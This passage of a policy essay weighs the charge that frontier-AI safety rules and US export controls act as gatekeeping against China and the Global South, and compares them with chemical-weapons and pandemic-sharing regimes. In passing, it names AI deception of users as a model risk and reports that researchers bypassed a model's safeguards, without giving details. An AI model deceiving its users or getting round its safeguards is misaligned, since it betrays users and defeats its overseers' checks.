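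In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) says the agenda itself is too narrow. She distinguishes *model risks* from *deployment risks*. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceive its users or help make a biological weapon. Deployment risks arise when an institution uses the system. For example, a credit-scoring system may shut informal workers out of finance, or an automated welfare system may offer no way to appeal. The UN's scientific panel found that translation systems had translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". A model can pass every frontier evaluation and still cause such harm, because the tests seldom include the languages and conditions in which people will use it.

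Many safety proposals also rely on institutions that some countries lack. A company's transparency report changes little unless a court, regulator or newspaper can act on it. Orembo's argument is about neglect, which is closer to selective application than to misuse. She calls the concerns about frontier models legitimate and does not accuse anyone of bad faith. Her argument supports adding harms in Africa to the agenda, but it gives no reason to stop testing models for biological weapons risks, because a pandemic would reach African countries too.

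Many people in developing countries want rules for frontier AI. Kenya belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, and Orembo proposes a regional institute under the African Union to test imported systems. Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, though signing committed them to little. In a speech at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa announced a call for binding "red lines" on AI by the end of 2026. This support is consistent with the Pakistani delegate's complaint, because a government can want strict rules and also want a say in writing them, as African governments did with the responsibility to protect (R2P).

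### When the gatekeepers are companies

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He held the company mainly responsible for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson has also complained of fear-mongering, though Sacks's concern was the harm to American companies.

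*Regulatory capture* means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Applied to AI, this is a charge of gatekeeping against companies rather than states, and the usual mechanism would be the cost of compliance. A safety test that costs ten million dollars is a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue but could bankrupt a start-up.

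Amodei answered in 2025 that the Californian transparency law Anthropic had supported exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main requirements. This is a good answer about start-ups, but it is less convincing about Anthropic's larger rivals, especially Chinese ones. The Associated Press notes that Chinese companies' models are often cheaper than the American companies' best. Limits on chips for China would therefore help Anthropic commercially, whether or not they improved safety. In the September essay, Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", a promise that both Sacks and the *Global Times* could quote against him.

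The internet scholar Dave Karpf draws a different conclusion from the same facts. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can make AI more dangerous. But he notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, preparing to sell shares to the public, and talking about a $30 trillion market. He thinks a company in that position should not set the pace for everyone, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. Sacks wants to reduce Anthropic's influence so that there will be fewer rules, whereas Karpf worries that the companies will end up policing themselves.

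The economist Bruce Yandle described in 1983 how two groups can support the same law for different reasons. Baptists backed bans on selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking sinful, and bootleggers gained customers when the shops closed. An AI company can have both kinds of motive at once. Evidence that Anthropic would profit from a rule therefore doesn't show whether its founders believe the safety warnings, and even if they do, the rule may be badly designed.

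### Sincere objections and strategic ones

Whether an objection is sincere matters to negotiators, because a government that sincerely objects to a rule might accept it once the problem is fixed. Three tests help them judge sincerity.

China's behaviour is partly consistent with its complaint about American policy. It has kept a register of algorithms since 2022 and publishes warnings much like Amodei's, so it is not denying the risk. But it also restricts technology in the name of security when it has the advantage, and it seems to object to restrictions on access mainly when it is the one excluded. Since 2020 it has controlled exports of the algorithms that recommend content on apps such as TikTok, and in 2025 it required licences for rare-earth exports that foreign manufacturers depend on. As a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it has led the opposition to India's admission.

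Sacks does no better on this test. He supported a federal law to override state AI rules, as OpenAI and Google had asked, but did not call their lobbying regulatory capture. The Global South is too varied to judge as a bloc. Kenya has asked for more influence while taking part in the existing network, as one would expect of a government that believes in the rules.

*Does the claimant propose another rule?* Orembo proposes a shared African testing body and African languages in the safety benchmarks, both specific enough to carry out. China has offered a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai and 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, but has not yet said what the organization would require of a Chinese laboratory. The *Qiushi* article calls for red lines that nobody may cross, without specifying them, and for each state to choose its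 own way of governing AI. Brazil's 2011 note on protecting civilians was much more useful because it specified who would monitor an intervention and against what limits.

That may be changing. On 20 November 2026, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" on AI, and his treasury secretary said they had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. China's record of the meeting contains little more detail. Beijing's objection to the September plan will look more like an objection to unequal terms if it accepts a limit that applies equally to both countries, and like Russia's objection to coercion under R2P if it finds a reason to refuse every version.

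Uninvolved states repeat part of the charge. Costa Rica, which has no frontier laboratory and no quarrel with Washington, complained that the infrastructure and the evidence were in too few hands. Pakistan's complaint is weaker evidence, since Pakistan is a close partner of China and has long disputed the rules on nuclear exports. Both governments object to gatekeeping. Other governments do not seem to have joined the *Global Times* in calling Amodei's essay a disguised attack on China. The nearest thing to a neutral opinion was much milder. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), by a freelance policy adviser in The Straits Times, criticized Amodei's tactics without addressing his motives. It argued that he could not expect China to negotiate after he had called it a "grave danger".

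By these tests, the charge that a few countries and companies control the rules is well supported, even where the people making it have mixed motives. The charge that the danger itself is a pretext is poorly supported, and China's own publications are among the best evidence against it.

It is much harder to say how many people believe either charge. Officials' speeches and state newspapers show what governments want people to think. Nobody seems to have published a survey comparing belief in the pretext charge across countries, or coded the statements at the Geneva dialogue as Scherzinger did for Security Council debates on R2P. Researchers could use Chaudoin and Lim's method to describe the same limit on AI development to groups of people in the same four countries, telling each group that it came from a different source (Anthropic, the American government, the Chinese government or the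 UN's scientific panel) and asking what they think it is for.

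## Which AI policies lend the charge support, and where the comparison fails

Most international commitments on frontier AI are too weak to serve as gatekeeping. The measures strong enough to keep others out are American, and some of them would help American companies even if AI were harmless.

### Summit pledges from Bletchley to New Delhi

The commitments come mainly from a series of summits that governments originally designed to coordinate action against threats from advanced AI (Perrigo, 2026).

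| Commitment | Who made it | What they promised | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including China, and the EU | To identify shared risks from frontier AI and cooperate on them | None (governments only) |
| Seoul company pledges, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | To publish a safety policy, and not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep severe risks below limits they set | Zhipu; later 01.AI and MiniMax |
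| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | To make AI open, inclusive, ethical and safe | None (governments only) |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 89 countries and two international organisations | To spread AI's benefits, with trust and safety as one of seven themes | None (governments only) |
| New Delhi company commitments, February 2026 | American and Indian companies | To share evidence on how people use AI, and to test models in more languages | None named |

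None of these texts is legally binding. The Seoul pledge is the strictest, because it is the only one that could require a company to stop developing a model. But each company sets its own limits and decides whether it has reached them. Several also missed the deadline for publishing a policy. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed separate safety commitments through a Chinese industry body.

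The summits then moved away from severe risks. Chesterman (2026) reports in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that many attendees thought the Paris meeting resembled a trade show. Carnegie India's *For People, Planet, and Progress* describes a shift from talk of existential risk at Bletchley to talk of "secure and trusted AI" by New Delhi. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) reports that Abhishek Singh, an Indian official, said in New Delhi that all models had committed to the new company pledges. But Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists the signatories as Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and four Indian firms.

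EnterpriseAM reports that 89 countries signed the New Delhi Declaration, about three times as many as signed at Bletchley. Support grew while the subject became easier to agree on, much as it did with the responsibility to protect (R2P) after Libya. "Hollowing" is only partly the right word, because the Bletchley signatories had promised little in the first place, and testing models in more languages answers a real complaint from developing countries. So far, these pledges hardly restrain the companies that signed them, so it is hard to describe any of them as a device for holding others back.

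### Selling chips to China

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, to slow China's military modernisation. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) traces how the policy has changed since. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which gave trusted allies easy access to chips, denied rivals access and set quotas for other countries. The Trump administration announced in May that it would drop the rule, calling it a burden on industry and diplomacy. In December it approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

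A January 2026 regulation set the terms for selling H200 chips to China and Macau. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, these terms include independent testing in the United States and proof that American buyers have enough chips. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, the exported chips may not go to military users, and their total computing power may not exceed half that of the chips shipped to American customers.

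The ban on military users has an obvious security purpose, but the cap has one only if security means staying ahead. If a given number of chips were enough to build a dangerous model, the danger would be the same however many American customers had bought. Gupta and Reddie argue that Washington never defined the misuse it wanted to prevent, so "security" became a label for whatever threshold was convenient. This goes a little far, because a government that fears losing a war has a security reason to want a lead. But that reason is about China's strength, and would still apply if Chinese models were perfectly safe.

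### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent time on them in other countries' data centres. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to close this route. Its stated purpose was to stop companies from using it to get round existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers those companies' subsidiaries. The threshold for "significant" is a "total processing performance" of 12 million, with linked data centres counted together. Centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence.

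Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of these chips. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, they would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report a model. The rule therefore covers much more than the training of giant models. A low threshold is not absurd, though, because a few hundred chips can still run many copies of a finished model, including for a cyberattack.

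The same regulation requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because someone might divert them to China. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore install chips in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The difference has some security basis, because Washington can more easily investigate and punish an American company. But Washington could have offered the same exemption to any local company that accepted inspections. The exemption instead depends on where the buyer has its headquarters, which makes this the clearest case of gatekeeping among the American policies.

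The rule hurts Chinese developers and Southeast Asian data centres and benefits American AI and cloud companies. American chipmakers also lose some sales, so it is not simple protectionism. There is a safety case for the rule, because fewer developers with large amounts of computing power are easier to watch. But it takes no account of how carefully a company develops AI, so a Chinese company gets no exemption for excellent safety testing, and an American company needs no licence even if it is careless. Without the rivalry with China, there would be little reason to write the rule this way.

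"Pretext" is still an odd word for the chip controls, because BIS said their purpose was national security, not protection against runaway AI. The mission statement under its announcement even includes "promoting continued U.S. strategic technology leadership". The safety argument for the controls comes more from people like Dario Amodei, who also openly wants a lead over China.

Other details could make Beijing suspect that the rule was meant as something to bargain with. It took effect on 19 November, the day Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. According to the announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". But officials often work to the dates of a summit, and the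 unusual authorship does not prove that the rule was written for bargaining.

### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the public version. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

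The US government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that the concern involved cybersecurity tasks such as finding software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

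This order is hard to explain as help for American industry. The risk consultancy RANE (2026) warned that such limits could slow American innovation and hand Chinese competitors a victory. Domestic critics suspected instead that the administration was punishing a company it disliked. The Defense Department had been trying since February to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes this history, but concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

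On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It reportedly got approval for a broad launch on 8 July, twelve days later, while the controls on Anthropic lasted nearly three weeks. The similar treatment makes a private grudge against Anthropic less likely as the main explanation, though Anthropic received an order rather than a request.

A way to bypass the safeguards on a model that can find software flaws is a good reason to suspend access temporarily, with or without international competition. But nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model, since an American criminal could use the same bypass as a foreign one. The government probably chose export law because it already had that power. Just Security argues that a general licensing scheme would need authority from an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and that courts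 would quickly block a scheme without it.

The choice of law affected who regained access to the models. The government cleared Mythos 5 for American organisations first, while Anthropic said it would work with officials to extend access to foreign partners. So a measure that may have been sincere still made foreigners wait longer than Americans.

### Testing that is voluntary on paper

Ten days before the order to Anthropic, Trump had signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It called for a "voluntary framework" for reviewing frontier models and disclaimed any intention to create mandatory licensing. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but has not published it.

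Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, argued in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the programme was really an involuntary approval system. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reached the same conclusion. Officially, a company may refuse to participate, and the argument at Just Security suggests that it could win in court if the government tried to force it to participate. But the order to Anthropic showed other companies that the government could take a new model off the market by other means. OpenAI cooperated, but said it did not want this kind of access process to become the long-term default.

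There is a strong safety case for testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, and here the immediate burden falls on American companies. The problem is that the framework is unpublished. After the Libya intervention, critics could compare NATO's conduct with the text of Resolution 1973, but nobody outside this process can check whether officials have exceeded the framework's terms, and honest officials cannot use it to clear themselves. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approvals "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS.

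The Center for American Progress imagines the president giving early access to one political party, or approving a model from a company his family has invested in while blocking its competitor. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but a system in which either could happen unseen will attract such accusations. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the legal group Protect Democracy has sued to get information about the framework.

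In *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare analysis, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters most abroad because few governments can test a frontier model on their own.

### Who got Mythos early

Anthropic itself had already decided in April 2026 not to release an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic instead gave it to selected organisations for defensive work, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

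Safety is a strong reason for the limited release, and no competitive motive is needed to explain it. A general release would have given attackers the model at the same time as defenders. Anthropic still benefited, because important customers got an early look at its strongest product. The selected organisations gained time to fix their systems. Tuhu Nugraha, an Indonesian technology writer, objects in Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma* that most developing countries did not get this time. They also had no say in what counted as too dangerous or who could be trusted.

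How much the excluded countries lose depends on the software. When a Glasswing partner repairs a widely used operating system, everyone who installs the update benefits, in any country. But a government that built its own tax or identity system gets no such help, and attackers may soon have a similar model. Anthropic could address this gap without releasing the model to everyone, for example by checking such systems on request. Limiting access is therefore easier to justify than any particular choice of who gets it.

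### Who is in the room

In 2024 a UN advisory body recorded which states had joined seven major AI governance initiatives. Chesterman, the body's principal researcher, writes that only the seven members of the G7 had joined them all, while at least a hundred other states had joined none. The first figure is less significant than it seems, because one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers that no other state could join. The second is more troubling, because other initiatives, such as the OECD's principles, were open to outsiders.

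The New Delhi Declaration would change that count considerably. Its signatories include Egypt, Oman, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, although about a hundred UN members did not sign. Every UN member can also attend the new Global Dialogue on AI Governance. But most of these countries still have no part in testing frontier models, the stage at which someone decides whether a danger is real.

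The international network of AI safety institutes lends the charge of pretext some support. Its founding members in November 2024 were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In February 2026 Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, described his country as the only member from the Global South. Singapore is sometimes counted as part of that group, but it is richer than most of Europe. China was not a founding member. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), led by a Chinese researcher and a Cambridge researcher, proposes a system centred on the UN instead.

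Thigo also said "the global north of artificial intelligence is two countries and a few companies". This describes the divide better than the usual split between rich and poor countries, since most of Europe also depends on American or Chinese models. Countries can also change sides. At the New Delhi summit, whose theme was sharing AI's benefits, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supplies meant to counter China, according to Fortune (2026). India had earlier joined several export-control groups it used to denounce, including the one for missiles.

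### Do compute thresholds shut out latecomers?

Many proposed rules apply only to models whose training takes more than a set number of operations. Gupta and Reddie argue that such thresholds become a barrier for developers in the Global South and leave them dependent on services from richer countries. Compliance costs are also harder for small laboratories to bear.

Supporters reply that a high threshold never applies to a small laboratory, and the arithmetic supports this. An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. At two dollars an hour, that costs roughly $140 million, and anyone who can spend that much can afford to write a safety report. At 10²⁵ operations, where the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, the cost falls to about $14 million, which a well-funded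 start-up could pay.

Computing power also gets cheaper, so a threshold that covers only the largest developers today will later cover smaller ones, even though the leaders faced no such duties at the same stage. Legislators can raise the threshold or exempt companies with low revenue, as California did. The objection is much stronger against quotas. A reporting threshold lets a latecomer buy as many chips as it can afford, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule would have limited how many chips could enter its country.

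Gupta and Reddie's other criticism may be more damaging. They point out that Ukraine's army uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on modest chips, and that Chinese companies trained DeepSeek-R1 and other strong models on chips that complied with American controls. A threshold can therefore miss dangerous systems. Developers burdened by a rule that misses much of the danger will suspect that it has another purpose.

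### Where the comparison with older rules holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons in nuclear history. Several treat advanced chips as the counterpart of uranium, because only a few companies make them and governments can track physical goods. Others warn that a "club" of advanced states would divide countries into ranks, as the nuclear rules did.

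The nearest precedent may be the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented in 1946, before the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). An international authority would control all dangerous nuclear activities, and the Americans would give up their own bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A proposal to widen the American lead in AI first, and then negotiate limits with China from that position, invites the same objection. According to one of the works Hatz reviews, the NPT became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

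The comparison with R2P and the Iraq inspections also holds where a few governments judge the danger on evidence that others cannot see. The order to Anthropic rested on a finding, and the company said nobody had explained that finding to it in detail. A foreign government would have been even less able to assess it.

### Where it fails

Nuclear rules let the leading powers keep weapons they denied to others. In AI, the first hard restraints fell on the leading companies, which lost weeks of sales in June 2026. This counts against the idea that safety is simply a cover for American advantage, but the government only limited who could use the models. It did not stop Anthropic or OpenAI from developing stronger ones. Similarly, the nuclear powers promise under the NPT not to transfer their weapons to anyone else, but that promise does not reduce their own arsenals. A limit on development in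 the United States would be much better evidence.

The summit pledges also differ from the older rules in applying only to those who sign. R2P was not a binding treaty either, but the Security Council could authorise bombing in its name against a government that objected. Nobody can use the Seoul pledges against a company in Brazil that has not signed them. The comparison is closer when governments make a pledge a condition for selling a model or buying chips, as critics say has happened with the American testing framework.

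Companies also make decisions that states made in the nuclear case. Chesterman notes that a small number of them decide what to build, how fast and when to release it. When Anthropic chose who would get Mythos Preview, an excluded government had no vote and no treaty to invoke. A company has more to gain from exclusion than most nuclear exporters did, so its motives are easy to suspect. But it cannot invade anyone, and governments can regulate it. Libya was so damaging because it raised the fear that a ruler might lose his country by accepting a safety rule. A company's release policy raises no closely comparable fear.

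The greatest difference is that anyone can copy a published model. Developers of *open-weight* models publish the numerical values that make the model work, and Khawam points out that they then lose control of it. Enriched uranium has to be produced or shipped, whereas a country can download a capable Chinese model and run it on its own computers, and no supplier can later take it back. The November rule abolished the export category that the Biden administration had created for the weights of advanced models, but that category had never covered published weights.

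Open weights make restrictions on access to AI less effective, so excluded countries have less to complain about than countries without nuclear technology did. Open weights also make those restrictions harder to justify. A government can defend an unequal rule if it keeps a dangerous ability out of the wrong hands, but once anyone can download that ability, the rule mostly restricts people who obey it. Chip controls are the exception, because running a model for millions of users or training a new one still takes hardware that a few countries control.

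## Rules that kept or regained acceptance after a dispute

Almost every country still takes part in three older regimes that went through serious disputes. Each regime gave doubtful governments a different reason to stay. The Chemical Weapons Convention imposes the same ban on all members, including those that already had the weapons. The World Health Organization's influenza framework gives countries a claim on vaccines in return for virus samples. The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries extra time to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals and paid for the transition.

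### A ban without exceptions

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, forbids members to develop, possess or use chemical weapons and requires those that have them to destroy them under inspection. Eight countries declared stocks totalling about 72,000 tonnes, of which the United States and Russia held more than nine-tenths. Both missed the final deadline of April 2012. Iran accused the United States of breaking the treaty, but the other members let both countries finish under closer reporting. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023. The treaty's agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), then confirmed that every declared stock had been destroyed.

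India's behaviour is the best evidence that equal rules helped. In the 1990s India denounced the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as discriminatory, yet it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention at the start, admitted to a stockpile it had previously denied having, and destroyed it by 2009. Equality was probably not the only reason. Chemical weapons are of limited use against a modern army with protective equipment, and India was about to test nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia also valued the chemical weapons they gave up much less than their nuclear arsenals.

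Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention also treat members equally. OPCW inspectors visit chemical plants in any member country under the same rules, which depend on the chemicals a plant handles. Under the NPT, by contrast, the five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to open to inspectors. Equality under the chemical convention isn't complete, because chemical exporters, like nuclear exporters, have a supplier group, and Iran and others have long complained about its restrictions.

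### Inspections that a state cannot refuse

Routine visits cover only the sites that a government declares. The convention also provides for *challenge inspections*, in which any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The agency's 41-member Executive Council can stop a frivolous or abusive request, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority. The inspected government gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country and must let it into the site within 108 hours of its arrival.

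A government with nothing to hide about chemical weapons may still have other secrets at an inspected site. *Managed access*, which British officials helped to develop by holding practice inspections at their own military sites, lets it protect them. The government may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to whether banned substances are present. It may also let inspectors pick a few rooms at random instead of opening every door. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion another way. Managed access limits what any inspector can see, unlike UNMOVIC's attempt to prevent espionage in Iraq by changing who employed the inspectors.

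Nobody knows how well challenge inspections would work in a real dispute, because no government requested one in the convention's first 25 years. An accuser would have to reveal some of its intelligence, would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing, and might face a request for inspection in return. The United States also weakened the system with a 1998 law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

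### The vote on naming the users

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but attacks with chlorine and sarin continued. The OPCW could report that someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who. A joint investigation with the UN named those responsible until late 2017, when Russia vetoed its renewal.

In April 2018 an attack on the town of Douma killed more than 40 people. A week later, as OPCW inspectors were arriving in Syria, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites without the Security Council's approval. Russia called this aggression. But the strikes lasted one night and left Bashar al-Assad in power, so they were hard to describe as a repeat of Libya.

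That June a British-led group called a special session of the OPCW's members. McLeish records in *Chemical weapons* that they voted 82 to 24, with 26 abstentions, to let the agency identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. The decision also allowed the agency to help any member investigating an attack on its own territory. About sixty members did not vote. China, India, Iran and South Africa joined Russia in voting against the decision. Nine African governments voted in favour and seven against.

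In *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* (2018), the head of Russia's delegation accused the sponsors of politicising the agency. He argued that the convention gave none of the agency's bodies the power to assign blame, so members would have to amend it first. He also argued that assigning blame was part of the power to coerce states, which belongs only to the Security Council.

The first argument has some basis, because the convention does not mention attribution. But Russia could have blocked either route it recommended, since a single opposing vote defeats an amendment and Russia has a veto in the Security Council. The second argument is mistaken, because naming a culprit is different from punishing one, and the decision did not authorise sanctions or force.

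Russia's suspicion of the agency had some basis. In April 2002 the United States organised a vote to remove the OPCW's first director, José Bustani. Washington accused him of mismanagement. Bustani said he was removed because he was trying to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have sent inspectors there and weakened the case for war. An international tribunal later ruled that his dismissal was unlawful. After the 2018 decision, two former inspectors claimed that the agency had suppressed doubts about the Douma attack. The agency's new attribution team re-examined the evidence and blamed the Syrian air force in 2023, but its finding could not reassure anyone who distrusted the agency as a whole.

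### What happened to the convention afterwards

Opponents of the 2018 decision first tried to cut off its funding. According to McLeish, 27 members of the Executive Council voted for the agency's 2019 budget and five against, one vote short of the two-thirds it needed. The full membership then passed the budget by 99 votes to 27. Russia and China proposed a working group to review how the agency would carry out the decision, but their proposal was defeated by 82 votes to 30.

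The attribution team blamed Syria's air force for several attacks and the Islamic State group for one. In April 2021, members suspended Syria's voting rights and barred it from standing for the Council or holding office in the agency, as the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR) recounts. No member had received such a penalty before.

Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government began working with the inspectors. On 9 July 2026 the Council restored Syria's rights. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026), the decision rewarded Syria's willingness to destroy "previously hidden stockpiles of toxic munitions". Qatar proposed the decision, which had 66 co-sponsors, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights*, 2026). That November Syria destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW supervision,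 the Syrian state news agency reported (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*).

These finds support the inspectors' old complaint that Assad's declaration was incomplete, which his government and Russia had dismissed as political. The new government has an interest in discrediting its predecessor, but it cannot easily fake munitions that outside inspectors examine. Russia welcomed the July agreement as a step towards closing the Syrian file, but Britain disagrees about what remains to be done. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties* says the agency will continue to attribute responsibility for attacks since 2013.

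Russia has lost influence over the OPCW but has not left the Chemical Weapons Convention. It lost its seat on the Executive Council in 2023 and failed to regain it in 2024 and 2025. In 2024, Russia's ambassador called its exclusion "clear evidence of the crisis" in the organisation (TASS, *Russia fails to get seat at OPCW Executive Council*). In November 2025, Russia received 51 votes, while Slovakia got 107 and Slovenia 122 (TASS, *Russia unable to regain OPCW Executive Council seat*).

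So the dispute remained about how to apply the convention. Russia claimed to be defending the convention even when it opposed the 2018 decision. Compliance has held up less well. Britain accuses Russia of habitually using prohibited chemicals in Ukraine, and says in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* that the OPCW will provide expertise to a Ukrainian investigation into who was responsible. Britain also wants Sudan's government to publish its findings on reports of chemical attacks there.

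### Virus samples in return for vaccines

Influenza vaccines depend on a network of laboratories that the World Health Organization (WHO) has run since 1952. National laboratories send virus samples, WHO's reference laboratories pick out the dangerous strains, and companies make vaccines from them. For decades, countries sent samples without any claim to the vaccines.

In early 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu abroad, though the virus was killing more people there than anywhere else. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Rich countries had reserved much of the world's vaccine manufacturing capacity, so Indonesians might have been unable to afford the vaccine, or even to find it.

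Supari later suggested in a book that the United States might use the samples to make biological weapons. Some of the network's genetic data was held in a restricted database at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, but no evidence of a weapons project has emerged. The complaint about vaccines was much stronger. Two years later, during the swine flu pandemic, rich countries bought most of the early supply, and many of the doses that WHO sent to poorer countries arrived after the peak.

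Withholding samples was still dangerous for everyone, including Indonesians, because nobody could track how the virus was changing. This gave both sides a reason to bargain. In 2011 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which says that sharing viruses and sharing benefits are equally important.

Under the framework, a vaccine company that wants samples of a potential pandemic strain must sign a contract with WHO and choose at least two commitments from a list. The options include donating about 10 percent of its output during a pandemic, reserving a similar share for WHO at an affordable price, and licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Companies that use the network also pay about half of its running costs, a contribution originally set at $28 million a year.

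The framework ended the standoff, and the money has helped poorer countries build up their laboratories. The promise of vaccines is untested because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2009. An export ban, like the one India imposed on Covid-19 vaccines in 2021, could prevent a willing company from delivering its 10 percent. The contracts apply to physical samples, but companies can increasingly design a vaccine from a virus's genetic sequence alone.

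### The unfinished annex

WHO's members have tried to extend the bargain to other diseases. On 20 May 2025 they adopted a Pandemic Agreement under which participating manufacturers would make 20 percent of their pandemic production available to WHO, at least half of it as a donation. But they left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, and governments cannot sign the agreement until they have adopted that annex.

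Negotiators missed the first deadline for the PABS annex in May 2026 and gave themselves another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the Africa Group and European Union models that they discussed that July. Both models include a network of laboratories under WHO, recognised databases for genetic sequences, and binding contracts. They differ on who would hold the samples and data, on what conditions others could use them, and when a company would start to owe something in return.

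Negotiators also disagree about how much to settle in advance. More than 80 states, many of them African, want standard contracts written into the annex. The alternative is to set minimum requirements and let WHO bargain with each company. In September, negotiators had still not decided whether to exclude influenza viruses, which have their own framework, according to an account from the advocacy group Third World Network (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO*). After two more weeks of talks in November, member states repeated that they would finish by May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

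The earlier agreement was easier to reach because influenza vaccine makers need new strains from WHO's network every year, which gave countries that withheld samples leverage. A country where a new disease appears may have much less. In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days without needing a sample. Developing countries therefore want payment for sequence data as well as samples, but many researchers and companies want the data to stay freely available.

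### Ten more years and a fund

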